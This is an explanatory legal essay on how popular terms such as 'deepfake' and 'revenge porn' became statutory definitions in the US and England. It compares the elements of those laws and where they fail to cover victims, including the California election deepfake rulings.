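# How popular terms for AI harms become legal definitions, and which harms those definitions miss

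## How a popular word becomes a legal category

Deepfake, catfishing, revenge porn and nudify are popular names for harms people do to one another with images, false profiles and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. A deepfake shows someone in a scene that never happened. Catfishing means luring a person into a relationship under a false identity. Revenge porn means sharing someone's intimate pictures without permission, and nudifying a picture means making the clothed person in it look naked. These are folk terms, which spread through the press, social media or everyday speech before any law defined them. Legislators have since used such words to name bills, and online platforms have written rules around them.

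A word coined for one striking case tends to keep the details of that case. "Deepfake" suggests a video, and "revenge porn" suggests a vengeful former partner. If a law requires such a detail, it has a definitional gap, because it does not cover similar harms without that detail. An enforcement gap is the broader difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that leads to legal action, whatever the cause. It also includes cases in which the victim never reports the harm or the police cannot trace the offender.

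A slang term becomes law in roughly five stages. Someone coins the word, and journalists spread it. A legislator then puts it in the title of a bill because it is short and voters recognise it. Drafters turn it into a list of conditions, called elements, and the law applies only to cases that meet all of them. Finally, regulators, and judges if a dispute reaches them, decide what those elements mean. "Deepfake" went through the first three stages in little more than a year.

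### The Reddit user called "deepfakes"

In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces in place of the performers'. He called himself "deepfakes", from "deep learning" (the branch of AI he used) and "fake". Cole (2017) described his work in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, published on 11 December by Motherboard, VICE's technology site. Her main example was a video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot.

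He told Cole that he was a programmer with an interest in machine learning, and that he had used free software and pictures from image searches, stock photos and YouTube. From a few hundred pictures of one face he generated millions of distorted copies, and he trained a neural network to turn the copies back into the originals. When he fed in a picture of someone else's face, the network processed it as another distorted copy and produced the face it had been trained on. An AI researcher Cole consulted thought an ordinary graphics card could do this in hours.

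In that first report, "deepfakes" always refers to the man, and his videos are called "fake porn". By the middle of January 2018, other Reddit users had built FakeApp, a simple program that let anyone use the method. Cole's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (VICE, 2018) already uses the username as a common noun for any AI-generated video that attaches one person's face to another's body.

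Hardly anyone took the Gadot video for real. Cole wrote that it would not fool a careful viewer, because a box sometimes appeared around the face and the mouth did not quite match the words. A journalist who saw it that year later wrote in 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* that such videos never fooled the newsroom. The porn performer Grace Evangeline told Cole that she objected to the fakes because they took consent away from the women in them. Many drafters nevertheless made believability a condition of their laws.

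Dictionary definitions of "deepfake" kept other parts of the original case. *Seeking to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws* (Meneses, 2024) compares the definitions in nine online dictionaries and Wikipedia. Eight of the ten mention video, four cover sound, three mention images, and none mentions text. Only one requires a bad motive. Meneses picked the ten for variety and had no sampling rule, so the counts are a rough guide to what a reader who looks up the word will find. He considered the omission of text the main fault. In 2020 Reuters discovered that Oliver Taylor, supposedly a British student with bylines in the *Jerusalem Post* and the *Times of Israel*, did not exist. None of the ten definitions covers articles by an invented author, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

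### Titles, defined terms and elements

Meneses then turned to legislation and found that several famous "deepfake laws" do not contain the word. Journalists and scholars often call Virginia's 2019 law the first of its kind in the United States, but it never uses "deepfake". The two laws that California passed the same year, one on sexual images and one on election campaigns, do not use it either. Meneses left all three out of his sample for that reason, and complained that avoiding the word causes misunderstanding. That may be true for newspaper readers, but the omission makes no difference to a defendant in Virginia, because legislators there described the conduct as making or altering a picture so that it depicts a recognisable real person.

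A law's title, its defined terms and its elements are separate. The title is a label for citing the law. A defined term is a word or phrase that the statute gives its own meaning, whatever it means elsewhere. The elements are what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the federal law against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or fabricated intimate images of an adult that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The word "Deepfakes" appears only in the Act's full name, Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks. The Act instead defines the term "digital forgery", a fabricated intimate image of an identifiable person.

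Earlier federal bills show the same split to different degrees:

- Senator Ben Sasse's bill of December 2018, the U.S. Senate's *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* (2018), had the word in its title and also defined it, as a record that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable observer. The heading over the offence was "Fraud in connection with audiovisual records".
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deepfakes Report Act of 2019* (2019) put the popular word in the title and defined "digital content forgery" instead. That term covered text, which none of Meneses's dictionaries did.
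- The U.S. House of Representatives' *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021) had the word in its title as an acronym, built from the initials of a much longer official name. Its duties attached to an "advanced technological false personation record", which the drafters defined as a deep fake that met further conditions.

The bills of 2018 and 2021 never became law, but Louisiana and Minnesota enacted definitions in 2023 that repeat long passages from those bills.

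Lawmakers have long treated titles lightly. Hansard (1914), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that when the House of Commons debated the name of a nationality bill, one member said that a short title is "not a table of contents", and the minister, Harcourt, called it "only a statutory knick-knack". American judges do give a title one modest role. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the defendant had helped to overbill Medicaid, the public health insurer, for a psychological test, in a claim totaling $338. Because the claim included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors added a charge of "aggravated identity theft", which carries a mandatory two years in prison.

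The case depended on whether Dubin had "used" the number and whether he had done so "in relation to" the fraud. Both phrases can be read broadly or narrowly. To interpret them, the justices looked at the section's title, asked what people ordinarily mean by identity theft, and held that misuse of the identity must be at the crux of the crime. Dubin had lied about who did the testing, not about who the patient was, so they rejected the reading under which he had been convicted.

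Only the legal elements decide a case, though a popular phrase in a heading can influence how a court reads an ambiguous element. It should have much less effect on a clear one. Someone who published a nude made in Photoshop would have little success arguing that a "deepfake" requires AI, because Congress wrote that a digital forgery may be made with AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means".

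### Eight elements

Laws on fabricated media draw on the same eight elements. Few use all of them, but the federal offence of publishing a digital forgery of an adult does.

| Element | The question | The TAKE IT DOWN Act's answer, for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Act | What must the accused have done? | Published the image through an online service |
| Medium | What kind of material? | A visual depiction |
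| Technology | Made how? | With software, AI or any other technological means |
| Person depicted | Must it show someone real? | Yes, an individual whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature appears |
| Realism | Must it look authentic? | Yes, a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image |
| Content | What must it show? | Something intimate that the person did not voluntarily expose in public or commercially, and that is not of public concern |
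| State of mind | What must the accused have known or wanted? | Knowing publication, plus either intent to harm or actual harm |
| Consent | Did the person agree? | No consent to publication |

A case must meet the requirement in every row to fall within the definition. A cloned voice fails on medium, a woman invented by the software fails on person depicted, and a picture that never leaves its maker's phone fails on act. The porn performers whose bodies appeared in the 2017 videos would also struggle to qualify, because they are identifiable only by something like a birthmark and had exposed what the videos show in a commercial setting.

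*Subtlefakes* describes a newer problem with content. Its reporter coined the word for pictures on the social network X in which someone has used AI to make a real photograph of an actress slightly more revealing or suggestive. In one, the actor Xochitl Gomez appears to bend over in a car park, though in the original she was looking over her shoulder. Such pictures are far more convincing than the Gadot video, but they seem to fall outside the federal offence because they show no nudity or sexual act. The route to a legal category starts this way, with a journalist naming a harm that the older word fits badly.

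Opinions differ most on the technology element of a definition. Meneses wants every definition to mention AI, to keep the concept clear and exclude ordinary editing. His example is a May 2019 video, a "cheapfake" made with simple editing, in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. A law meant to protect people has more reason to be technology-neutral, describing the conduct or the harm without naming the tool, because a victim suffers the same injury from either kind of fake. Congress named AI but added a phrase broad enough to cover almost any tool, so its definition is nearly technology-neutral.

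### Offences, claims and duties

The same definition has different effects depending on the kind of law that contains it. A criminal offence lets the state prosecute and punish. The maximum sentence for a digital forgery of an adult is two years in prison. A civil claim lets the victim sue for money or a court order. Congress created one for intimate images in 2022, but whether it covers digitally altered pictures is unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US organisation that supports victims of image-based sexual abuse, points out in its FAQ that a civil claim is also worth little against a defendant with no money.

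A platform duty falls on the company that hosts the material. Since May 2026, covered platforms in the United States have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, enforces these requirements. This part of the Act does not repeat the realism test or the harm condition, so a platform may have to remove a picture even if prosecutors could not convict the person who published it.

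A labelling duty allows the material to circulate but requires its maker to disclose that it is artificial. The 2021 House bill would have required a watermark in moving images, a spoken notice in sound recordings, and written text along the bottom of the picture. The bill also shows that one definition can be used in several kinds of law. It would have created a prison term of up to five years for failures to label with certain harmful purposes, a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per record, and a right for the people depicted to sue.

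### Why courts read criminal definitions narrowly

Courts have less room to stretch a word in a criminal offence than in the other laws. Sidhu (2025), in *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, sets out the reasons the US Supreme Court has given. People must be able to tell beforehand what is forbidden, and a vague offence invites the police to enforce it arbitrarily. Judges may strike down an offence that is too vague, or save it by reading it narrowly. For example, Congress made it a crime to defraud people of "honest services", and in 2010 the Court limited the phrase to bribes and kickbacks. Courts also consider what Congress meant to cover, and they are wary of readings that would catch people with no guilty state of mind.

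In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), prosecutors charged a police officer with exceeding his authorised access to a computer because he had searched a police database for purposes his department prohibited. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded it, since he was entitled to use that database. The justices observed that the government's reading would make an employee who read personal email on a work computer a criminal.

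The rule of lenity resolves doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, but only if the statute is still ambiguous after a court has applied the other tools of interpretation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025). The guide also notes that courts will not read extra language into a statute. A court therefore cannot treat a cloned voice as a "visual depiction" because the harm is similar, and the legislature would have to amend the definition to cover it.

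### The advocates' case against the word

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative explains in *Guiding the Narrative* that it tries to avoid words that abusers created. It objects to "revenge porn" because "revenge" suggests that the victim provoked the abuse, and because some victims feel that "porn" trivialises their private pictures. "Deepfake" comes from the Reddit account that distributed the forged images. The organisation prefers "sexually explicit digital forgeries", and chose "forgery" to convey both the fraud and the lack of consent.

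Other organisations have also moved away from popular terms. According to PC Gamer's *Twitch starts to address 'deepfake porn'* (2023), the streaming site Twitch dropped the phrase "deepfake porn" that year on the advice of experts including the law professor Danielle Citron, a vice-president of the Initiative. SWGfL, the British charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, favours "synthetic". Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI, and the term implies no bad purpose.

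The advice to avoid the word "deepfake" had reached some legislators by September 2024, when *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024) surveyed the state laws. Several used "synthetic media" or "digital depiction" instead. None used "sexually explicit digital forgeries", though some federal bills did. Williams could not tell whether avoiding "deepfake" gives prosecutors any legal advantage, and there is little reason to expect that a new label alone would.

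The argument from respect for victims is a good one, and legislators can act on it without any drawback as long as the elements stay the same. But "forgery" also implies that the thing can pass as genuine. The Initiative's definition requires a picture to be "virtually indistinguishable" from an authentic one, and Congress's requires it to be "indistinguishable". Yet *Subtlefakes* notes that sexual fakes need not be believable to cause psychological and material harm. The Gadot video, in which a box occasionally appeared around the face, might well have fallen outside the federal definition.

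## "Revenge porn": how a motive in a name became an element of the offence

Laws against "revenge porn" came a few years before laws against "deepfakes", and English legislators have already replaced their first definition because they found it too narrow. In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales, wrote that the motive for revenge porn is usually to humiliate the victim after a perceived wrong, such as a break-up or rejection. The Commission noted that people sometimes also use the term for pictures stolen from a celebrity's phone, where the hacker and victim may never have met. The English offence of 2015 kept the motive implied by the name but did not require the offender and victim to have had a relationship.

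### The offence of 2015

The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* does not use the words "revenge porn", but a barristers' briefing, 5RB's *'Revenge Porn' becomes a specific criminal offence*, treated section 33 as the offence that covers it. The section took effect on 13 April 2015. A prosecutor had to prove that the accused had disclosed a private sexual photograph or film to someone other than the person in it, without that person's consent, and "with the intention of causing that individual distress". The maximum sentence was two years in prison.

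Anyone could commit the offence, whether or not they had ever known the victim. An intention to cause distress is also somewhat wider than revenge, since people sometimes try to hurt someone who has done nothing to them. But subsection (8) made the intention harder to prove, because a court could not find it merely because distress was a natural and probable consequence of sharing the picture. If a man showed his friends a nude of a colleague for a laugh, the fact that anyone could have foreseen her distress was not enough to prove he intended it.

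The name "revenge porn" made a motive seem a natural part of the crime, but it was probably not the only source of this element. The preceding section of the Act concerns an older offence of sending letters with intent to cause distress or anxiety, so the drafters had existing wording to draw on. The voyeurism offence of 2003 also depended on a motive, sexual gratification, although no slang term lay behind it.

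In *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2017), law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley proposed replacing "revenge porn" with the phrase in their title. Legal Cheek's *Why it's time to rename and reclaim 'revenge porn'* (2017) quotes their reasoning that criminal law expresses society's condemnation in the hope of changing behaviour, and that it can do so only if the crime is labelled correctly. McGlynn added that the new term also covers other abuse, such as upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes). *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'* (McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton, 2017) placed revenge porn on a continuum of sexual abuse and criticised new laws for typically dealing only with vengeful ex-partners.

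The wording of section 33 did not limit the offence to ex-partners. In practice the intent element tended to do so, because intention is easiest to prove against someone who sends the picture to the victim's family with an insulting message.

### Why the 2015 offence left out fakes

Parliament excluded most fabricated images two years before the Reddit user "deepfakes" began posting. Under section 34, a "photograph or film" had to contain an image that someone had really photographed or filmed, so a picture generated entirely by software was not covered. Section 35 dealt with altered and combined pictures. The explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* give two examples that the offence did not cover: an ordinary photograph altered to make it sexual, and an ordinary photograph of a person merged with a sexual one that did not originally show them.

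A nudified photograph matches the first example. The 2017 video with Gal Gadot's face matches the second, because the sexual footage was real but she was in it only through editing. A genuine nude was still covered by the offence even if someone cropped or retouched it.

An ex-partner who posted a faked nude committed no offence under section 33, even if the motive was spite. Both the popular term and the statute were based on real pictures, of the kind that couples take and one of them later misuses. By 2021 this was badly out of date. The Law Commission cited a single website for stripping the clothes from photographs of women, which had received 38 million hits in eight months.

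### Reports, charges and dropped cases

Foot Anstey's *"Revenge Porn" and Section 33*, a law firm's review of the offence's first year, counted 206 prosecutions. Figures from 34 police forces, cited by the Law Commission, show at least 28,201 reports between April 2015 and December 2021, of which 6.2% led to a charge or court summons. As reports grew, the number of defendants dealt with by magistrates' courts fell from 294 in 2017 to 221 in 2021. In 2021 alone, reports rose by 39% to 7,357 across 38 forces, according to The Independent's *Third of revenge porn cases dropped by victims*.

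Refuge (2023), a domestic abuse charity, obtained records of 13,860 intimate image offences from 24 police forces, covering January 2019 to July 2022. Only 4% ended in a charge or summons, and the police closed 22% because of "evidential difficulties". In about 35% of cases, the police had identified a suspect but the victim could not or would not support a prosecution (Today's Family Lawyer, *Charging rates remain "woefully low" for intimate image offences, say Refuge*).

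These records do not isolate the effect of the intent element. "Evidential difficulties" could mean that nobody could prove an intention to distress, or that nobody could prove who had posted the picture. Even if all of those cases failed on intent, more ended because the victim withdrew. The records also omit cases that the police never recorded because they told the victim that no crime had taken place. Many victims told the Law Commission during its consultation that the need to prove a motive had led to no prosecution, according to *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims*, its announcement of the proposals.

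Another reason some victims withdrew was that the law gave them no automatic right to anonymity, because Parliament had not classed section 33 as a sexual offence. The Commission gave the example of a man who secretly photographs a woman during sex, hacks another woman's phone for her private pictures, and uploads both sets to cause distress. The woman he photographed has lifetime anonymity because she is a victim of voyeurism, but the woman whose phone he hacked does not.

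### The Law Commission's criticism and the new offences

Parliament first widened the offence to cover threats to share a picture, after a campaign by Refuge. The amended section of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* still required an intention to cause distress.

The Law Commission recommended removing that requirement from the basic offence. It argued that people share intimate images for a joke, for money, for status, in exchange for other pictures or for no clear reason, and that the victim suffers whatever the reason. Under the old law, a man could admit that he had shared a picture without consent and still escape prosecution if nobody could prove that he meant to cause distress. The rules were also inconsistent. Someone who secretly recorded a woman to distress her and then shared the recording committed an offence only by sharing it, because the voyeurism offence required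 a motive of sexual gratification.

Of the 354 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, more than 300 supported an offence that applied regardless of motive. The Commission proposed a basic offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, and without a reasonable belief in consent, with a maximum of six months in prison. It made motive an element of more serious offences, with maximums of two or three years, for people who act to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim or for sexual gratification. The Commission explained that the higher sentences reflect the offender's culpability and do not mean that the victim suffers more.

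Parliament adopted the scheme for sharing in the Online Safety Act 2023, which repealed sections 33 to 35 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* on 31 January 2024 and put new offences into the Sexual Offences Act 2003:

- **Section 66A** concerns a different act, sending someone a picture of genitals, and still requires a particular purpose.
- **Section 66B** contains the basic sharing offence, which needs no motive, the two more serious versions, and an offence of threatening to share. For a threat, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, explains that the offender must intend the victim, or someone who knows the victim, to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about that fear.
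- **Section 66C** lists exemptions.
- **Section 66D** defines the terms, including what makes an image intimate.

The offences in section 66B cover a picture that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, so they include convincing fakes. Victims also have automatic anonymity. The charging rate nevertheless fell from 5.8% in 2021–22 to 4.5% in 2024–25, according to Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap*. Proof of motive was therefore probably not the main obstacle in the cases police recorded.

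### The same element in Georgia and Hawaii

American legislators carried the motive over into laws on fabricated images. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 337* (2020) extended an existing offence to any "falsely created videographic or still image" of a nude adult. Posting one is a crime only if the post amounts to harassment or costs the person shown money, and has no legitimate purpose for that person. The state code defines harassment as conduct intended to cause the person substantial emotional harm, according to Justia's *Prohibition on Nude or Sexually Explicit Electronic Transmissions* (2022). The Assembly's *Senate Bill 78* (2021) raised the penalty for posting on public web pages, and the definition of harassment was still in the code in 2022.

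Hawaii's offence includes the word "revenge" from the popular term. The state already punished people who disclosed a real nude image with intent to substantially harm the person depicted, "or as an act of revenge or retribution". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Privacy* (2021), also known as SB 309, added fabricated images that appear to depict a known person and repeated the same wording. The phrase is still in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Violation of privacy in the first degree*, which legislators amended again in 2024.

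In July 2026 Hawaii added three laws beside that offence:

- The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Privacy* (2026) created a felony that covers computer-generated images. It requires an intent to compel the victim to do something, or an aggravating fact such as bodily injury, death or a victim who is a minor.
- The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2026) lets victims sue without proving any wish to harm. But the image must be "private", which generally means that someone made or obtained it in circumstances where the victim could expect privacy. A fake nude made from a public profile picture may not qualify.
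- The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a claim over a realistic AI imitation that causes harm, including emotional distress, whatever the publisher's motive.

Hawaii's new felony statute opens with a finding about "image-based sexual abuse", the term McGlynn and Rackley proposed. In it, legislators acknowledge that offenders often want money, power, control or sexual gratification. Yet if an adult victim suffers no physical injury, a conviction still depends on proof of what the offender intended. The legislators adopted the term without making the legal change that McGlynn and Rackley wanted it to bring.

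### An admirer and a seller

A man might use AI to make a realistic nude of a singer and post it on a fan forum, saying he adores her. Another man might sell the same picture to strangers. Such defendants are plausible. Williams points to reporting from South Korea, where many people who make sexual deepfakes of pop stars say they admire the women or find them attractive.

| Law | The admirer | The seller |
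|---|---|---|
| England, 2015 to January 2024 | Not covered, because the image is fabricated | Not covered, for the same reason |
| England, basic offence since January 2024 | Covered | Covered |
| Georgia, 2020 offence | Covered only if she loses money | Covered only if she loses money |
| Hawaii, 2021 offence | Not covered without proof of intent to harm | Not covered without proof of intent to harm |
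| Hawaii, 2026 felony | Covered only if she suffers bodily injury or dies | The same, unless he also uses the picture to blackmail her |
| Federal offence, 2025 | Covered if it causes her harm | Covered if it causes her harm |

Even if the picture had been real, neither man would have committed the English offence of 2015 unless he also meant to distress her. Jurors do not have to believe a defendant who says he admired the victim, and his messages or choice of audience may show that he meant to distress her. The intent element is the greatest obstacle to conviction when there is no such evidence, as with an anonymous post to strangers. In Georgia and Hawaii, the federal offence covers much of the conduct that state law misses because actual harm can take the place of intent, but federal prosecutors have to take the case.

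### Free speech and the motive test

Williams explains that legislators include intent clauses to limit how far the laws restrict free speech. A ban on every sexual image made without consent could cover satire, political commentary and news reporting, and requiring intent to harm is one way to separate abuse from these. The requirement also protects people who forward a picture thoughtlessly from conviction, which matters when the penalty is prison.

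Motive is a poor way to separate abuse from protected speech, though. A satirist who draws a politician naked usually means to humiliate him, while a man who sells fake nudes of a student may feel nothing towards her. The 2015 Act protected the press through a defence for public-interest journalism that did not depend on the intent element.

The Law Commission had to make its proposals comply with the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It replaced the motive test in the basic offence with a defence of reasonable excuse, which covers sharing in the public interest. Its example was an image of a sexual encounter that is the only way to prove a news story of substantial national interest. The proposal would put a heavier burden on publishers than the 2015 Act, under which a journalist had only to produce enough evidence to raise a defence and prosecutors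 then had to disprove it. The Commission wanted defendants to prove their excuse on the balance of probabilities.

A recent dispute in Georgia suggests that free-speech advocates may care more about the content a law covers than about motive. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 398* (2026) would have created an offence of "virtual peeping": using generative AI to make obscene images of an adult while knowing that the person had not consented. The offence would not have required a wish to harm. The ACLU of Georgia (2026), a civil liberties group, opposed an earlier version that also covered non-obscene images, because it could have caught satire and parody. The group became neutral after legislators removed that part.

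To be obscene, however, material must show sexually explicit conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, so a fake picture of a woman simply standing naked might not qualify. The bill did not pass, and it would have left the 2020 harassment clause unchanged.

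## "Deepfake" in US state law and in the courts

Besides motive, US states' definitions of a deepfake differ on medium (video only, or pictures and sound as well) and realism (how convincing the fake has to be). In *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, Fichtner and Strader (2026) searched for every state law on the subject from January 2018 to May 2025 and found 89, in 41 states. They sorted the banned conduct into four groups: child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images, election deepfakes, and newer uses such as commercial impersonation and fraud. Because the definitions varied so much, Fichtner and Strader called for consistent ones.

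The total has grown since then, though the counts conflict. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating the Patchwork of Federal and State AI Deepfake Laws*, Michigan became the 47th state with a deepfake law in August 2025, leaving only Alaska, Missouri and New Mexico without a comprehensive one. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which draws on a tracker of state bills up to April 2026, lists Michigan among three states that have never introduced such a bill. The tracker, which finds bills by keyword, seems to have missed Michigan's. It is more useful for showing the pace of legislation, and lists more than 400 bills since 2019, 125 of them from 2025.

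### Video, pictures and sound

Texas and Minnesota both passed laws against sexual deepfakes in 2023, and both laws used the term "deep fake." Texas defined it as a video "created with the intent to deceive" that appeared to show a real person doing something that never happened. This definition was close to the word's original meaning, and it left out still pictures, including those that nudification apps produce. Williams pointed out in 2024 that a young woman whose Instagram photo someone had turned into an explicit image would probably have a legal remedy in California but not in Texas.

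Her comparison is now out of date. The Texas Legislature amended the definition, effective 1 September 2025, replacing "video" with "visual depiction". The offence, in the Texas Penal Code's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025), now covers photographs and digital images as well as film and video. It applies whatever software was used to make them, because the definition includes the same catch-all phrase as the federal one.

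A more cautious draft in the Texas Legislature would have added "deep fake image" to the existing "deep fake video" and kept the intent to deceive in both definitions. The version that passed dropped that intent, so someone who knowingly makes or distributes the material without consent can now be guilty even without meaning to deceive anyone. But the definition still covers only what people can see, so a cloned voice on its own is not "deep fake media" in Texas.

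Minnesota's definition was broader from the start. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts* lists video, film, sound recordings, electronic images and photographs, and adds "any technological representation of speech or conduct substantially derivative thereof". That phrase might cover an animated figure built from someone's recordings. It probably does not cover an invented email or article, because "thereof" refers back to recordings and pictures. The Revisor's *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025) repeats the definition for victims who sue.

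The definition lists sound recordings, but the criminal offence largely excludes them because the fake must depict either intimate body parts or a sexual act. A sound recording cannot depict body parts, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that faked sounds of sex "depict" a sexual act.

The two states also punish different acts. In Texas, producing the material is enough, while in Minnesota the accused must have published it or passed it to someone other than the person depicted. Minnesota legislators have since tried to stop such pictures from being made by banning the tools that make them, but a federal appeals court has temporarily blocked that ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

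### Two kinds of realism test

In Minnesota, a deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something the individual said or did. Texas has also had a realism test since September 2025, which requires that the material appear to a reasonable person to show a real person and be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the real person".

The old Texas definition had no such test, although anyone who meant to deceive would normally have tried to make the video convincing. The amendment therefore widened the offence on medium and intent but narrowed it on realism. For example, a clumsy face-swap video sent to a woman's employer in the hope of fooling him could have met the 2023 definition, but it no longer does if a reasonable person could tell it from a real recording.

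A caption can matter in Minnesota, where a jury has to consider what a viewer would believe, but not in Texas, where a jury has to compare the picture with a real one. Texas legislators also expressly ruled out the defence that the material "indicates, through a label or otherwise, that the depiction is not authentic".

Some states have no realism test. *Seeking to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws* quotes Wyoming's 2021 law, which applies to a computer-generated image that "purports to represent an identifiable person". According to Williams, an unrealistic image might still be criminal in Indiana but would not be in Idaho or New Hampshire. She expected realism tests to keep obvious parodies and holiday e-cards out of court, but warned that they could also block victims' cases when the abuser had made a crude fake or labelled the image as fake.

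### A crude picture labelled as fake

Suppose a man copies a colleague's photograph from their employer's website and pastes her face onto a naked body. The edit is poor, with too long a neck and mismatched skin tones. He writes "FAKE" underneath and posts the picture on a public web page with her name. She is an adult and did not consent to any of it, and everyone at work recognises her.

The table gives the result under five definitions. The last column gives the result if one fact changes and the man has used a good AI tool, so the picture looks real but still has the label.

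| Law | Crude and labelled | Convincing and labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2023 wording | Not covered, because it is a still image | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Texas, since September 2025 | Not covered, because it is easy to tell from a real photograph | Covered |
| Minnesota | Not covered, because a reasonable person would not believe it | Uncertain, because the label may prevent belief |
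| Georgia | Covered if it is harassment or costs her money | The same |
| Indiana, as Williams described it in 2024 | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |

Under the 2023 Texas wording, the case would fail because of the medium, however realistic the picture was. Today a Texas prosecutor could meet the medium requirement, but the case would still fail because the picture is not realistic enough. The label would not be the reason, since it would not have helped the man if he had used better software.

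The realism requirement also defeats the case in Minnesota, but there the label may matter too. The offence requires that artificially generated body parts be "presented as" those of the person depicted, and a man who writes "FAKE" under a nude can argue that he did not present them that way. The law is generous to victims on identification, however, because the colleague's name next to the picture would be enough even if her face were unrecognisable.

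Georgia's offence has no requirement about how the image looks. The outcome depends on the harm clause described in the previous section, so a prosecutor would probably have to prove that the man meant to cause serious emotional harm. The label could help prove this if it suggested that he was mocking her. In Indiana he could be convicted despite the crudeness and the label, provided the other elements of the offence were met.

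The picture humiliates the colleague in every row, whether or not anyone believes it is real. A realism test makes more sense in election law, where the harm is that voters believe something false.

### California's two election laws

By October 2025 more than 25 states had laws on political deepfakes, up from five before 2024, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025). Some, such as Colorado, Oregon and Wisconsin, mainly require disclosure, while others, such as South Dakota, ban deceptive fakes for a period before an election. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* noted that most states rely on civil penalties but that Texas and Minnesota have made such deepfakes a crime.

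The best-known dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president. In it an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X, the social network he owns, without saying it was a parody or that AI had produced it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day, as his lawyers recount in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

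The first law, AB 2839, banned people from posting or sharing "materially deceptive" election communications, such as a video that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, and let others sue over them. It also covered fakes of election workers and voting machines. Satire was lawful only with a label. Kohls's lawyers say that legislators had removed an outright exception for satire, and that the required label was too large to fit on his videos.

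The second law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, and then to remove or label it. Platforms had 72 hours after a report to remove content, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The law covered only content that falsely appeared to be authentic. The content also had to be "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026). Alliance Defending Freedom wrote the brief for the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee, among others.

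John Mendez, a federal judge in California, struck down both laws in August 2025 for different reasons. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. "They don't have anything to do with these videos," he said of the platforms. The conflict with Section 230 was enough to decide the case, so he did not rule on whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

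Mendez did strike down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He had already suspended it in October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom signed it. The law restricted speech because of its content and viewpoint, so the state had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025), Mendez accepted that election integrity was a compelling interest. But he found that legislators had gone straight to "complete censorship" when they could have relied on fact-checking and on people responding to the fakes. They had also let people sue who could not have suffered any injury.

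California replied that the law did not censor satire, because a satirist only had to add a disclaimer. Mendez answered that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and was itself an undue burden. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyers could not say whether Kohls's video broke it. The idea of electoral harm gave speakers no workable standard either. Better wording about realism would not have fixed this flaw in the definition, because any effective attack on a candidate, honest or not, is likely to harm the candidate's prospects.

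California appealed in September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that in January 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655. X and the other challengers filed their replies in March. Haynes Boone described the state as appealing both rulings, but the issues in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief concern only AB 2655, so the decision against AB 2839 appears to stand. If the appeals judges reject the Section 230 argument, they or Mendez will have to address the First Amendment objections he left undecided.

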